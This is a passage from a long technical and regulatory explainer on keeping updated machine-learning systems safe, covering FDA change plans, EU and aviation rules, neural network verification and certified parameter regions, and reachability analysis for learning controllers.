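Another rule stops planned updates from lowering the standard for other products. Many makers bring a device to the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version that the FDA authorised before any planned updates. Makers can use an updated version for the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it through a later submission.

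### Automatic updates and local versions

In all six of the FDA's examples the manufacturer does the retraining and testing, and nothing in the procedure so far requires a device to change itself. The guidance also covers automatic updates made by software, and the FDA is willing to consider plans for them. It asks the manufacturer to state which updates are automatic and how often they will happen, and suggests that the manufacturer "establish boundaries or guardrails" around them. It also recommends discussing such a plan with the agency before submitting it.

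This allows more than aviation regulators do, but it isn't a general permission. The FDA acknowledges that automatic updates add complexity and will judge them by the benefits and risks of the particular device. Choosing the boundaries is the difficult part. A certified parameter region would work, if someone can prove one. If the device instead relies on a test before each update, it needs suitable test cases with known correct answers, and new ones as its patients change.

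A plan must also say whether all devices will receive the same update or whether some will get local versions, adapted to one hospital or even one patient. The manufacturer of the ventilator software, for example, installs the retrained model only at the sites it suits, and the labelling has to describe the version each site has. Local versions can fit patients better, but there are fewer cases to test each one on. A hospital that sees 100 episodes of instability a year would need ten years to collect the 1,000 test cases in the monitor example. A manufacturer can pool cases from several hospitals, but the pooled result is then weaker evidence of how the version performs at the hospital it was made for.

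### The FDA's 2026 questions about generative AI

Change plans are harder to apply to generative AI, because its inputs and outputs are open-ended and its behaviour depends on more than the model. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is not draft guidance, and the agency left open whether its ideas would need new legal powers. Covington notes that the FDA's earlier work on AI devices also began with a discussion paper, in 2019, and that the main guidance came years later.

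*FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, lists the changes that concern the FDA. The manufacturer may retrain the model or update other software, the model may continue to evolve in use, or another company may alter the device's underlying foundation model, a large general-purpose model that its developer offers to many customers. To control changes, the manufacturer could do anything from keeping internal records to getting FDA authorisation before each one. A change plan is one possible mechanism in between.

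Every change plan assumes that the manufacturer decides when its device changes, and changes by another company undermine that assumption. A hospital's software could behave differently on Tuesday because a cloud provider replaced a model on Monday night. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such changes. It also suggests that the foundation model's developer could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file about the model. According to Innolitics, this file would include commitments to announce updates. In 2024, Innolitics proposed that manufacturers rerun a performance test every night. It now also advises them to negotiate contracts that fix the model version and require notice of changes. Fixing the version protects patients better, because a nightly test can leave them exposed to a changed model for a day and will miss any change in behaviour that its cases do not cover.

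The most contentious question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before release covers one version in one test population and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything, while monitoring finds failures nobody could have predicted. Innolitics would gain from an easier route to market, but the statistical part of its argument is sound. If a device makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 uses, there is less than a 10% chance that the error will occur at all in a study of 1,000 uses.

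On the same figures, at 1,000 uses a day, that device makes a dangerous error about every ten days, and patients bear the consequences until somebody notices. Monitoring is a reasonable substitute for prior evidence only if it detects errors quickly and the manufacturer can stop or reverse the device's use. It is a poor substitute where errors are irreversible or leave no trace in the records.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will go through with the exchange. Earlier guidance offered to let later data settle some questions about a device's effectiveness, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to do so. She also notes that acceptance criteria should come from design requirements, yet the paper does not discuss how a manufacturer should write those requirements for a device whose outputs vary. Monitoring cannot fill that gap. Under US quality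 rules, new verification after release is triggered by a design change. Performance can drift without one, so a plan built around discrete updates may never come into operation.

The consultation closed on 19 October 2026 and drew more than 500 comments, according to the professional society RAPS in *GenAI*. One disagreement is over how to divide the monitoring of devices in use among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others, which the FDA had asked about. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Their case is especially strong for updates, since a doctor who did not choose a new version, and may not know what changed, would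 struggle to test it. However, manufacturers depend on hospitals for much of the data that would reveal a problem.

Business groups worry more about how the rules affect investment and access. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools, discourage investment or cause the United States to lose its lead in medical AI. The Chamber supports grading devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Such a scale could help decide which changes a manufacturer may make on its own authority, but Covington observes that the FDA has not said how much scrutiny each level of risk would bring.

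### How other regimes handle change

Under Article 43(4) of the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk AI system that continues to learn does not need a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, for changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation. A new assessment is required after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

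This resembles an FDA plan, but the articles themselves do not list the data methods, statistical tests and release steps that the FDA recommends. Depending on the product, either the provider or an independent body carries out the first assessment, so some lists of planned changes receive more outside scrutiny than others. Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that keep learning in use to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This can happen when a hospital model learns from records that its own warnings have altered.

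These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists separately, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Aircraft and road vehicles mostly remain under their own approval laws, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

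Aviation is stricter, since the FAA wants each new version assured and leaves learning in operation to research. According to the FAA, conventional aviation assurance relies on a designer who can explain every aspect of the design and take responsibility for it, which is hard to do for a model that learned its behaviour from data. The agency plans to start with lower-risk uses and adapt its methods as it gains experience. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set a similar limit in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, which covers models that the developer trains before approval and then freezes.

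UN Regulation 156, which the EU, Japan and other countries apply to road vehicles, instead requires a manufacturer to have an approved software update management system. An authority examines how the manufacturer records software versions, protects updates from tampering, checks their compatibility with each vehicle and informs owners. The certificate for the system lasts up to three years. For every update, the manufacturer must assess whether the change affects any system that has type approval, the official approval of a vehicle model. If the approved characteristics change, the manufacturer must go back to the authority. A vehicle that receives updates over the air must be able to return to its previous software, or enter a safe state, if the installation fails.

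The regulation therefore gives good assurance that the right software reached the right car and that somebody considered its legal effect, but it does not set a pass mark for a retrained pedestrian detector. A manufacturer with an excellent update system could still distribute a worse model, unless the rules for the braking or driving function include a test that the model would fail. An FDA plan covers the content of future changes in more detail, but only for the changes it lists.

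### Whether a plan can cover enough

Agreeing on changes in advance lets manufacturers release improvements sooner. If a change needs a new submission that takes six months, patients keep using a faulty version for half a year after the manufacturer has fixed it, and a manufacturer that expects the delay may not bother with small improvements. A plan also requires the manufacturer to choose its pass marks before it has a new model to sell. Otherwise, a company that has spent a year on retraining can easily persuade itself that a 3-point loss of sensitivity doesn't matter.

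The objection to such a plan is that learning is most valuable when conditions change in ways that nobody planned for. Suppose a new treatment changes how a disease looks on a scan. If doctors also revise their definition of the disease, the model needs new data and a new reference standard, and the new standard alone puts the update outside the plan. The manufacturer must then make a new submission just as the old model is becoming less reliable. In the meantime, it can tell hospitals to stop using the device for the affected patients, but those patients then lose its benefit.

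A broader plan, such as permission for "any retraining that maintains accuracy", would avoid the delay. But it wouldn't specify which patients accuracy is measured on or whose diagnosis it is measured against, so the regulator would have little to assess and almost any update could qualify. The FDA offers a middle course, in which more comprehensive testing can support a wider set of changes. For example, a manufacturer that wants its software to accept any camera above a minimum specification can test it on cameras across that range, from near the minimum to the top. Those tests would still provide little evidence about how the software works with a thermal camera.

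Agreeing on changes in advance works well for gradual, repeatable ones, such as retraining on more cases of the same kind, where reviewing every version individually would add little if the tests are sound. The delay of a fresh review is easier to justify for a new function, a new type of input or a new group of patients, because the review may be the first time anyone outside the company asks what could go wrong. Developers can shorten the delay by submitting a revised plan as soon as they see a new kind of change coming. The FDA intends to focus its review on what has changed, so a manufacturer whose device is otherwise much the same can expect the review to deal mostly with the new plan.

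## Proving that an updated model still meets its constraints

The pass marks in a change plan are usually test scores, and a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. For some constraints, a developer can prove that a neural network meets them for every input in a stated range. Such a proof holds for one set of parameters, so after an update the developer has to prove the constraint again, adapt the old proof, or show that the new parameters fall within a range already proven safe.

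### What a verifier proves

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron adds up the numbers from the previous layer, weighted by the network's parameters. In many networks it then applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. A verifier is a program that takes a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and tries to establish whether

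f(x) is in Y for every x in X.

The result is a proof, a counterexample (an input in X whose output falls outside Y) or no answer within the time allowed.

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. One property to prove is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Infinitely many combinations of distance, speed and angle fit that description, so testing can't cover them all.

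Verifiers handle infinite sets of inputs by computing bounds on the output. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, give a small example in which the input can be anything from −5 to 3 and the output must stay between −2 and 12. A quick calculation bounds the output between 0 and 13. These bounds are an over-approximation, so the network may never produce 13, and the verifier can't yet determine whether the constraint holds. It splits the inputs at −1 and bounds each half separately. The outputs now lie between 2 and 10 for one half and between 0 and 5 for the other, which completes the proof. Most of the best verifiers split the problem this way until the bounds are tight enough.

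### Why the exact problem is hard

Each ReLU neuron has two cases, depending on whether its input is positive or negative. Once a verifier fixes the case for every neuron, the network reduces to a linear function, which is easy to check. But 300 neurons have 2^300 combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10^90. In practice, bounds on the neurons' inputs rule out most of these combinations, though no known method does this quickly for every network.

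In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues, who introduced the verifier Reluplex, proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A fast method that worked for all ReLU networks would therefore also solve thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known. The proof relies on the fact that a small ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "a or not b or c", holds.

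With 1 for true and 0 for false, one neuron can detect whether that clause fails:

ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

Each clause has a neuron that outputs 1 if all three parts of the clause are false and 0 otherwise, so the sum of these neurons is the number of broken clauses. The network's inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so each variable a needs two more neurons to compute ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. These values are summed over all the variables. An input that makes both totals zero is a solution to the puzzle, and a proof that no such input exists shows that the puzzle has no solution.

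The result concerns the worst case, and many networks are easier to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four verifiers solved all 100 of the competition's puzzles of this kind, which had up to 100 variables each.

### What current verifiers can do

The competition ran 13 verifiers on the same problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The results depend heavily on the network.

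| Networks | Property | Solved by the best verifier |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Safe advice in a range of situations | 186 of 186 |
| Indoor object recognition | Same label after a tiny camera movement | 99 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | Same label after small changes to the pixels | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifiers trained to be easier to prove robust | Same label after small changes to the pixels | 38 of 60 |

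Three verifiers solved every ACAS Xu problem within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. When researchers first tried these problems, some took days and some never finished. The result of 38 out of 60 understates what verifiers can do, because the organisers deliberately included many slow problems. They drew the 60 from a set of 60,000, and the leading verifier ran out of time on only 5% of that full set, although it had 1,000 seconds for each problem.

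The properties are also limited. In the indoor benchmark, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The pixel benchmarks test small changes to one particular image, so a proof shows that the network gives the same answer for nearly identical pictures, not that a car will recognise a pedestrian in a new street. Verification is strongest where the inputs are a few physical quantities, as in ACAS Xu.

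Verifiers can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 returned at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. An early prototype did so 955 times, the most of any verifier, while the fourth-placed verifier did so 94 times and the winner once. The organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance, so they usually catch a false proof only when another verifier finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every verifier to write out its proofs for a separate program to check. Until then, a developer who relies on a proof for a safety-critical system has good reason to run two unrelated verifiers.

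### Verifying every update from scratch

The simplest way to handle an update is to treat the new version as a new network and verify it from scratch. This works however much the parameters have changed, and it requires no theory about how the versions are related. For ACAS Xu, 186 problems at 116 seconds each take at most six hours on one machine, which is easily manageable for a developer who retrains once a month.

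Larger networks take far more computing time to verify. On one of the image classifiers in the competition, the leading verifier ran out of time on 1,433 of 10,000 properties. At 1,000 seconds each, those timeouts alone would take more than 16 days of computing for every update. Using more machines would shorten the wait but wouldn't prove the properties that timed out. If the verifier proved a constraint for the old version but times out on the new one, the developer doesn't know whether the update has broken the constraint or only made it harder to prove. The cautious rule is to count a timeout as a failure, which means rejecting some good updates.

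### Reusing parts of the old proof

An update often changes the parameters only slightly, so much of the old proof may still hold. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, reuse proofs that go through a network layer by layer. Such a proof defines a set S₁ that contains everything the first layer can produce, a set S₂ that contains everything the second layer can produce from S₁, and so on through the last set, which lies inside the set of acceptable outputs. After an update, it is enough to check that each new layer still maps its old input set into its old output set. Each check involves only one layer, so the checks can run in parallel.

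The sets in the old proof are usually larger than they need to be. In one of Cheng and Yan's examples, interval bounds put a neuron's value between 0 and 12. When the range of inputs grows slightly, the same method gives an upper bound of 12.4, and the old proof seems to fail. An exact calculation over those few neurons shows that the value never exceeds 6.2, so the rest of the proof still holds. On a one-tenth-scale lane-following vehicle, Cheng and Yan needed as little as 0.16% of the original proof time.

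Wei and Liu want to verify networks that adapt while in use, in systems that may not act on a new version's output until the check has succeeded. Their method keeps the earlier way of splitting the problem, reuses results for unchanged layers, and skips the calculation if the change is smaller than a margin computed earlier. They report speed-ups of up to 100 times, a best case from experiments that include changing inputs as well as changing networks.

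*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes IVAN, a tool that records, as a tree, how a verifier split the original problem. Each branch assumes that some neuron's input is positive or negative, and ends where the bounds were tight enough to complete that part of the proof. To verify the updated network, IVAN removes splits that helped little and starts from the ends of the remaining branches. In a small worked example, this reduces the bound calculations from nine to three. IVAN computes the bounds afresh for the new parameters, so an unsuitable tree can slow verification but can't lead to a false proof.

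On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as the ordinary verifier for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu. In the best case it cut verification time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. The gain depended on how much the parameters had changed. When Ugare and colleagues rounded one classifier's parameters to 16 bits, IVAN was 4.4 times as fast, but with coarser rounding to 8 bits it was only twice as fast. When they randomly changed every parameter by up to 10%, four of five networks took longer to verify than they would have from scratch, because the old splits no longer suited them. These experiments used rounding and random changes rather than retraining. Ugare and colleagues consider even a 2% random change larger than what typical fine-tuning causes, but a model retrained on a new hospital's patients might well change more in ways that affect verification.

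*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) covers changes to the constraint or the range of inputs while the network stays frozen. The method reuses combinations of neuron states that an earlier proof ruled out. This would suit a developer who wants to extend the operating domain of an approved model, but it doesn't help when the model's parameters change.

Ugare and colleagues also prove a result that points to another approach. If only the last layer changes, the old proof remains valid as long as the size of the change is at most

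m / (c·η)

where m is the margin by which the old proof succeeded, c the size of the weights that the property puts on the outputs, and η the largest possible size of the signals entering the last layer. With m = 3, c = 1 and η = 20, any change of size 0.15 or less is safe. The developer can calculate this before knowing what the update will be.

### Certifying a region of parameters in advance

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, turn this idea into a general method. They ask for a training procedure M that can't break a constraint whatever data it receives:

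E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ for every dataset D′

Here θ is the approved parameters and M(θ, D′) is the proposed change from training on D′. φ scores the model on one case from the original task, with input x and correct answer y, for example as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. E is the average over all cases the original task could produce, and δ is the highest average allowed. Since D′ can be anything, the guarantee holds even if an attacker supplies the new data. The guarantee is impossible if the approved model already breaks the constraint, and a procedure that never changes the model satisfies it trivially.

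To build a useful procedure, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a certified parameter region, which they call a locally invariant domain. It is a connected set T that contains θ and in which every θ′ meets the constraint:

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

Any training method is then safe if the parameters it produces stay inside the region T. A larger region generally leaves more room to learn. Finding the largest region is intractable if it can have any shape, so the implementation uses boxes, which set a minimum and maximum value for each parameter.

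### Interval bound propagation by hand

Someone still has to show that every point in a box is safe. Interval bound propagation does this by sending ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Take a network with one hidden neuron,

y = w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x)

and an input of x = 1. The approved parameters are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, so y = 2. Suppose that updates may move w₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and w₂ between 1.8 and 2.2.

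1. The product w₁ · x lies between 0.9 and 1.1.
2. ReLU leaves these positive numbers unchanged.
3. Multiplying by w₂ gives a lowest value of 1.8 × 0.9 = 1.62 and a highest value of 2.2 × 1.1 = 2.42.

If the constraint is y ≤ 2.5 for this input, all of the infinitely many parameter pairs in the box meet it. For large matrices, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a faster multiplication that works with the centre and half-width of each range. In this example it gives 2 ± (2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1), or 1.58 to 2.42. This range still contains every possible output, but it is slightly too wide, so with a constraint of y ≥ 1.6 the method would reject a box that meets the constraint. The whole calculation takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

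For a classifier, the method computes a range for the score of each possible label. If the correct label's lowest score is above every other label's highest score, all models in the box classify that case correctly. Otherwise the method counts the case as an error, even though some or all of the models may get it right. The share of cases counted as errors is an upper limit on the error rate of any model in the box on the sample.

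The box covers infinitely many sets of parameters, but only on the inputs in a sample, whereas a competition verifier covers infinitely many inputs with one set of parameters. Intervals can also cover ranges of parameters and inputs at once. If x in the example can be anything from 0.95 to 1.05, y lies between 1.54 and 2.54. This range no longer satisfies y ≤ 2.5, so the developer would have to shrink the box.

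### Finding a large box and staying inside it

The search for a good box is an optimisation problem. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues combine the size of the box and the constraint in one expression:

size(T) + λ · (δ − the bound on the average error in T)

The search alternates between two steps. One adjusts the edges of the box to increase the expression. The other raises λ when the error bound is above δ and lowers it when the bound is below δ, much like the self-adjusting penalties used in training. Because accuracy changes in jumps, the search uses a smooth substitute based on the probability the model gives to the correct label. The search can end slightly outside the limit, so a final check using real accuracy decides whether the box is valid.

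The boxes that allowed the most learning appeared early in the search and were not the largest. Continuing the search mainly widened the ranges of parameters that hardly affect the output, while parameters that the next task needed could barely change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes during the search, and in later training choose either the one nearest to the proposed parameters or the one that works best on the new data.

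To enforce the box, the program moves any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest edge after each training step, which is called projection. If a training step gives w₁ = 1.15 and w₂ = 2.05 in the example, w₁ becomes 1.1, w₂ stays the same, and y is about 2.26. After the model learns a second task, the developer computes a box for that task too and keeps later updates inside the overlap of the two, so the room for learning shrinks with every task.

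*SafeAdapt* (2026) uses the same approach for controllers that learn by reinforcement learning. The method collects examples of safe behaviour from an approved controller, certifies a box around that controller's parameters and clips each later update back into the box. The guarantee covers safety in the original task. Checking single decisions can't establish how the controller behaves over time.

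### Correcting for a limited sample

The constraint concerns all cases that the original task could produce, but the developer has only a sample. With an error score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the correction. To certify an error rate of at most δ with confidence 1 − β from N cases, the bound measured on the sample must be at most

δ − √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

Suppose the limit is 5%, the developer wants 99.9% confidence and there are 10,000 test cases. The correction is √(6.91 / 20,000), or 1.86 percentage points. The box therefore passes only if the measured bound is at most 3.14%, which means that there are no more than 314 cases that some model in the box might get wrong. With 1,000 cases, the correction is 5.9 points, which exceeds the limit, so no box can pass. Even a box with no errors needs at least 1,382 cases to pass.

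These figures apply to each group of patients or road users that has its own limit, and rare failures need far more data. For a detector that may miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000, the same formula requires about 345 million cases. If the detector makes no errors in the sample, an exact calculation requires only about 69,000, so a developer should use the exact method for strict limits. The cases must still be independent and representative.

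One calculation covers every model in the box because it uses the worst error any of them could make on each test case. Later training can therefore use any data, including the test cases, without weakening the guarantee, as long as the model stays in the box. The box must be fixed before anyone looks at the test cases used to certify it.

### Whether the same data can choose and certify a region

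Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say that the sample should be held out from training, but their pseudocode computes the box on the same dataset it uses to train the model. If a developer follows the pseudocode, the result will look better than it is, because the model has already been fitted to those cases and the search has then shaped the box to pass on them. The certificate is still correct for the sample, but Hoeffding's inequality no longer supports the stated confidence for new cases.

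Testing many boxes and selecting one that passes makes a false pass more likely. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 boxes, all slightly over the limit, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck. On average, one will pass. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is about 63%, even though each individual test has 99.9% confidence.

To fix this, the developer splits the data into three parts, training the model on one, searching for boxes on another and using the third only for certification. If the search saves ten boxes and the developer may use any that pass, dividing β by ten keeps the overall confidence at 99.9%. With 10,000 certification cases, this lowers the pass mark from 3.14% to 2.85%, which makes the test only slightly stricter. Splitting the data is a bigger drawback because it leaves fewer cases for each step, particularly in medicine,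 where labelled cases are scarce.

The problem returns when a region becomes too tight. In a variant of the method, the developer keeps some old data and computes a new region around the current parameters whenever learning stalls. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues draw 200 old cases per task for this step and may repeat it up to seven times. With 200 cases, the correction at 99.9% confidence is 13 percentage points, and reusing the same stored data weakens the statistics further. This is acceptable in a study of how well models learn, but a medical device would need a separate set of certification cases for each new region.

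### Results on images and text

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested the method on Split-MNIST, which divides images of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. A small network learned the tasks one after another. In the easiest setting, the network was given the pair each image came from, and all the methods designed to prevent forgetting did well. In the harder settings, it had to tell odd from even digits across all pairs or choose among all digits seen so far, and every method lost accuracy with each new task. The certified method performed about as well as methods that offer no guarantee, and in the odd-even setting it stayed more accurate on the first task.

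Keeping a model safe on the old task can leave very little room to learn the new one. In the hardest setting, with an ordinary box, accuracy on the second task was only 20%. It rose to 73% when the researchers used a small amount of data from the second task to choose which parameters could change, and froze the other 82.5%. Without data from the second task, the best result was 39%. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between runs. A developer with a change plan is well placed to use this technique, because the plan names the next change and the developer can collect data for it before computing the region.

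The extra computing time was moderate. Training on two Split-MNIST tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training and 70 for InterContiNet. That earlier method starts with large intervals and shrinks them until the accuracy is high enough, but they often shrank to almost nothing, which left the model unable to learn.

Split-CIFAR10 does the same with photographs of animals and vehicles. The researchers trained a larger network, ResNet18, on the first pair of classes and then updated only its final part. The certified method was more accurate than its competitors at telling animals from vehicles, but the minimum accuracy it guaranteed was lower than the accuracy the competitors achieved. Telling all ten classes apart remained very difficult for every method.

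For text, the researchers used large pretrained models from five companies to turn each message into a list of numbers. They trained a small classifier on top to recognise hate speech in one collection of comments, then adapted it to five others. In another experiment, they adapted a classifier for English reviews to judge the tone of reviews in other languages. The guarantees on the original task were substantial, and accuracy on the new one was sometimes slightly lower than with ordinary training and sometimes as good or better. The large models stayed frozen and the region covers only the single layer on top, so these results don't certify a large language model. If the supplier replaces the large model, the certificate no longer applies.

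### Where certified regions stop working

Interval bounds get looser as networks get deeper and wider, because the method doesn't track which values depend on the same source. Suppose a hidden value h lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and later neurons compute 2h and h. Their difference is h, so it also lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Interval arithmetic assumes that 2h and h can vary independently and gives a range of 0.7 to 1.3, which is three times as wide. In a deep network, this extra width accumulates from layer to layer.

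A range on a parameter in an early layer widens the final bounds more than a range near the output does, because it passes through every later layer. The search therefore gives early layers very narrow ranges, and in a deep network it may effectively freeze them. This is tolerable if the update only has to combine existing features in a new way. But if a car gets a new type of camera, its early layers may need to change because they process the raw image, and a region that holds them still would then prevent the update.

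The guarantee also covers only the old task. Suppose a hospital device certified on adults then learns from children's records. Staying inside the region keeps its average accuracy on adults above the limit, but the device could still be wrong about most of the children. The developer has to test the new task separately. If the hospital's adult patients change, the guarantee still applies only to the earlier population.

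How useful a certified box of parameter values is depends on how the system learns. A device that adjusts a few parameters every minute doesn't have time for a full proof between updates, but it can clip the parameters to the box with almost no computation. When a developer retrains a network every month, the box may exclude a much better model only because the bounds used to certify it are loose. The developer can instead train without the box, check whether the result falls inside it, and run a full verification if it doesn't.

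## Working out which states a learning system can reach

A proof about a neural network covers one decision at a time, showing that the output is acceptable for a given set of inputs. A machine makes thousands of decisions in a row, and each one changes the situation in which it makes the next. Whether a car ever hits anything depends on the whole sequence, so engineers have to analyse the network and the car's physics together to work out which states the car can reach.

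Verifiers can now easily check single advisories from ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked instead whether an aircraft that follows the advisories can still come too close to another. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. Their program started from every situation in which the two aircraft have no vertical separation and are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. It then traced paths backwards, one second at a time, to see whether any began outside the system's operating range of about 60,000 feet.

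Bak and Tran found that some cases ended in collision. Because they had rounded positions, speeds and headings to keep the number of cases finite, they made the rounding finer until they found collisions that also happened without rounding. A network can always order a turn when another aircraft is dead ahead, but still order it too late or reverse it a few seconds afterwards. These networks came from an early prototype, so the collisions are not evidence about later versions.

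### The reachable set

The reachable set contains every state that a system can get into from its starting states under the stated assumptions. With a frozen model, engineers can build it up step by step. If R(0) is the set of starting states and W is the set of possible disturbances, then

R(t+1) = all values of f(x, π(x; θ), w) with x in R(t) and w in W

where f is the physics and π is the model with parameters θ. The system is safe up to step T if none of the sets from R(0) to R(T) contains an unsafe state. For example, a car that starts 50 to 52 m from a wall at a steady 9 to 10 m/s will be 40 to 43 m away after one second.

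Engineers can also work backwards from danger, as Bak and Tran did. The backward reachable set contains every state from which the system can end up in danger, so the system is safe if it starts outside that set. This method suits a system that could start almost anywhere but has only a few ways to fail, while working forwards suits one with a few known starting conditions.

### Why no method works for every system

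Cars and aircraft are hybrid systems, which combine continuous quantities such as speed with discrete modes such as "cruising" and "braking". *What's decidable about hybrid automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1995) proved that reachability is undecidable for hybrid systems in general, so no program can work out for every hybrid system whether it can reach a given state. The problem is undecidable even for systems whose only continuous quantities are ordinary clocks and a single stopwatch, which is a clock that the system can pause.

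They also found a class of systems for which an algorithm always gives an answer. Each quantity must change at a rate within a set range, and the system must reset the quantity whenever it switches to a different range. In the longer journal version, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) describe a water tank whose level falls by 2 to 4 cm a second with the valve in one position and rises by 1 to 3 cm a second in the other. The level doesn't reset when the valve moves, so even this model falls outside the class. An engineer could still analyse one such tank, but the algorithm isn't guaranteed to give an answer for every system of this type.

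*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that neural controllers have the same problem. The proof uses a two-counter machine, a very simple computer whose program has numbered lines. Each line adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from a counter, jumps to another line if a counter is zero, or stops the program. No algorithm can predict for every such machine whether it will ever stop.

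Schilling and Zimmermann built a ReLU network that carries out one instruction of a two-counter machine at a time. Its inputs are the current line number and the values of the two counters, and its outputs are the same three quantities after the next instruction. The model of the physical system only passes these outputs back as the next state. The system therefore reaches the line marked "stop" if and only if the machine stops. An algorithm that solved reachability for all neural controllers could also determine whether any such machine stops, which is impossible.

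The undecidability proof relies on counters that can grow forever and a system that can run forever, but an engineer usually asks about a limited period, such as one trip or the next five seconds. If the number of steps is fixed and the physics is piecewise linear, a computer can calculate the exact reachable set, although the set may split into an enormous number of pieces. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that with nonlinear physics the problem is undecidable even over a limited time, and computes an over-approximation instead. Even when no method can work for every system, a proof for a particular car may still be possible.

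### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and the cost of grids

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the backward reachable set for almost any physics. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, describe it as a game in which the controller tries to avoid danger while the disturbance, which can react instantly to the controller's choice, tries to cause it. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest unsafe state, with a negative value inside the unsafe region. Let Vₖ(x) be the smallest distance to danger over the next k steps if both sides play as well as possible. In discrete time,

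- V₀(x) = l(x);
- Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ l(x), maxᵤ min_w Vₖ(f(x, u, w)) }.

In the second line, the controller picks the action u that gives the best result against the worst disturbance w. Because of the minimum with l(x), a path that hits an obstacle and comes out on the other side still counts as unsafe. States with V at or below zero form the backward reachable set. To analyse a specific network instead of the best possible controller, the engineer replaces the maximum over u with the action the network outputs.

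The computer usually stores V at points on a grid. With 100 points per dimension, a system with four state variables needs 100⁴ = 10⁸ points, which take up 400 megabytes at four bytes each. Six variables need 10¹² points, or 4 terabytes, and the computer has to update the value at every point at every step. A basic aircraft model has 12 variables, so it would need 10²⁴ points. According to *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018), grid tools can't handle more than about five dimensions without losing a lot of accuracy.

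Some systems can be split into smaller parts that a computer can analyse separately. Bansal and colleagues report exact results of this kind for a small helicopter with ten state variables near hover, but not every system can be split this way. Another option is to train a neural network to approximate V. This avoids the grid, but the resulting safety boundary is only an estimate, with no guarantee about the size of the error. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) add such a guarantee by using a logic solver to search for states where the network breaks the Hamilton-Jacobi equation by more than a set tolerance. They retrain the network on the failures the solver finds and repeat the search.

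### How over-approximations grow

Most tools for neural controllers avoid grids by enclosing the reachable set in a simple shape, such as a box, and calculating where that shape goes at each step. The shape is an over-approximation, meaning it contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones, so the system is safe if the shape never includes an unsafe state. If it does include one, the result is inconclusive.

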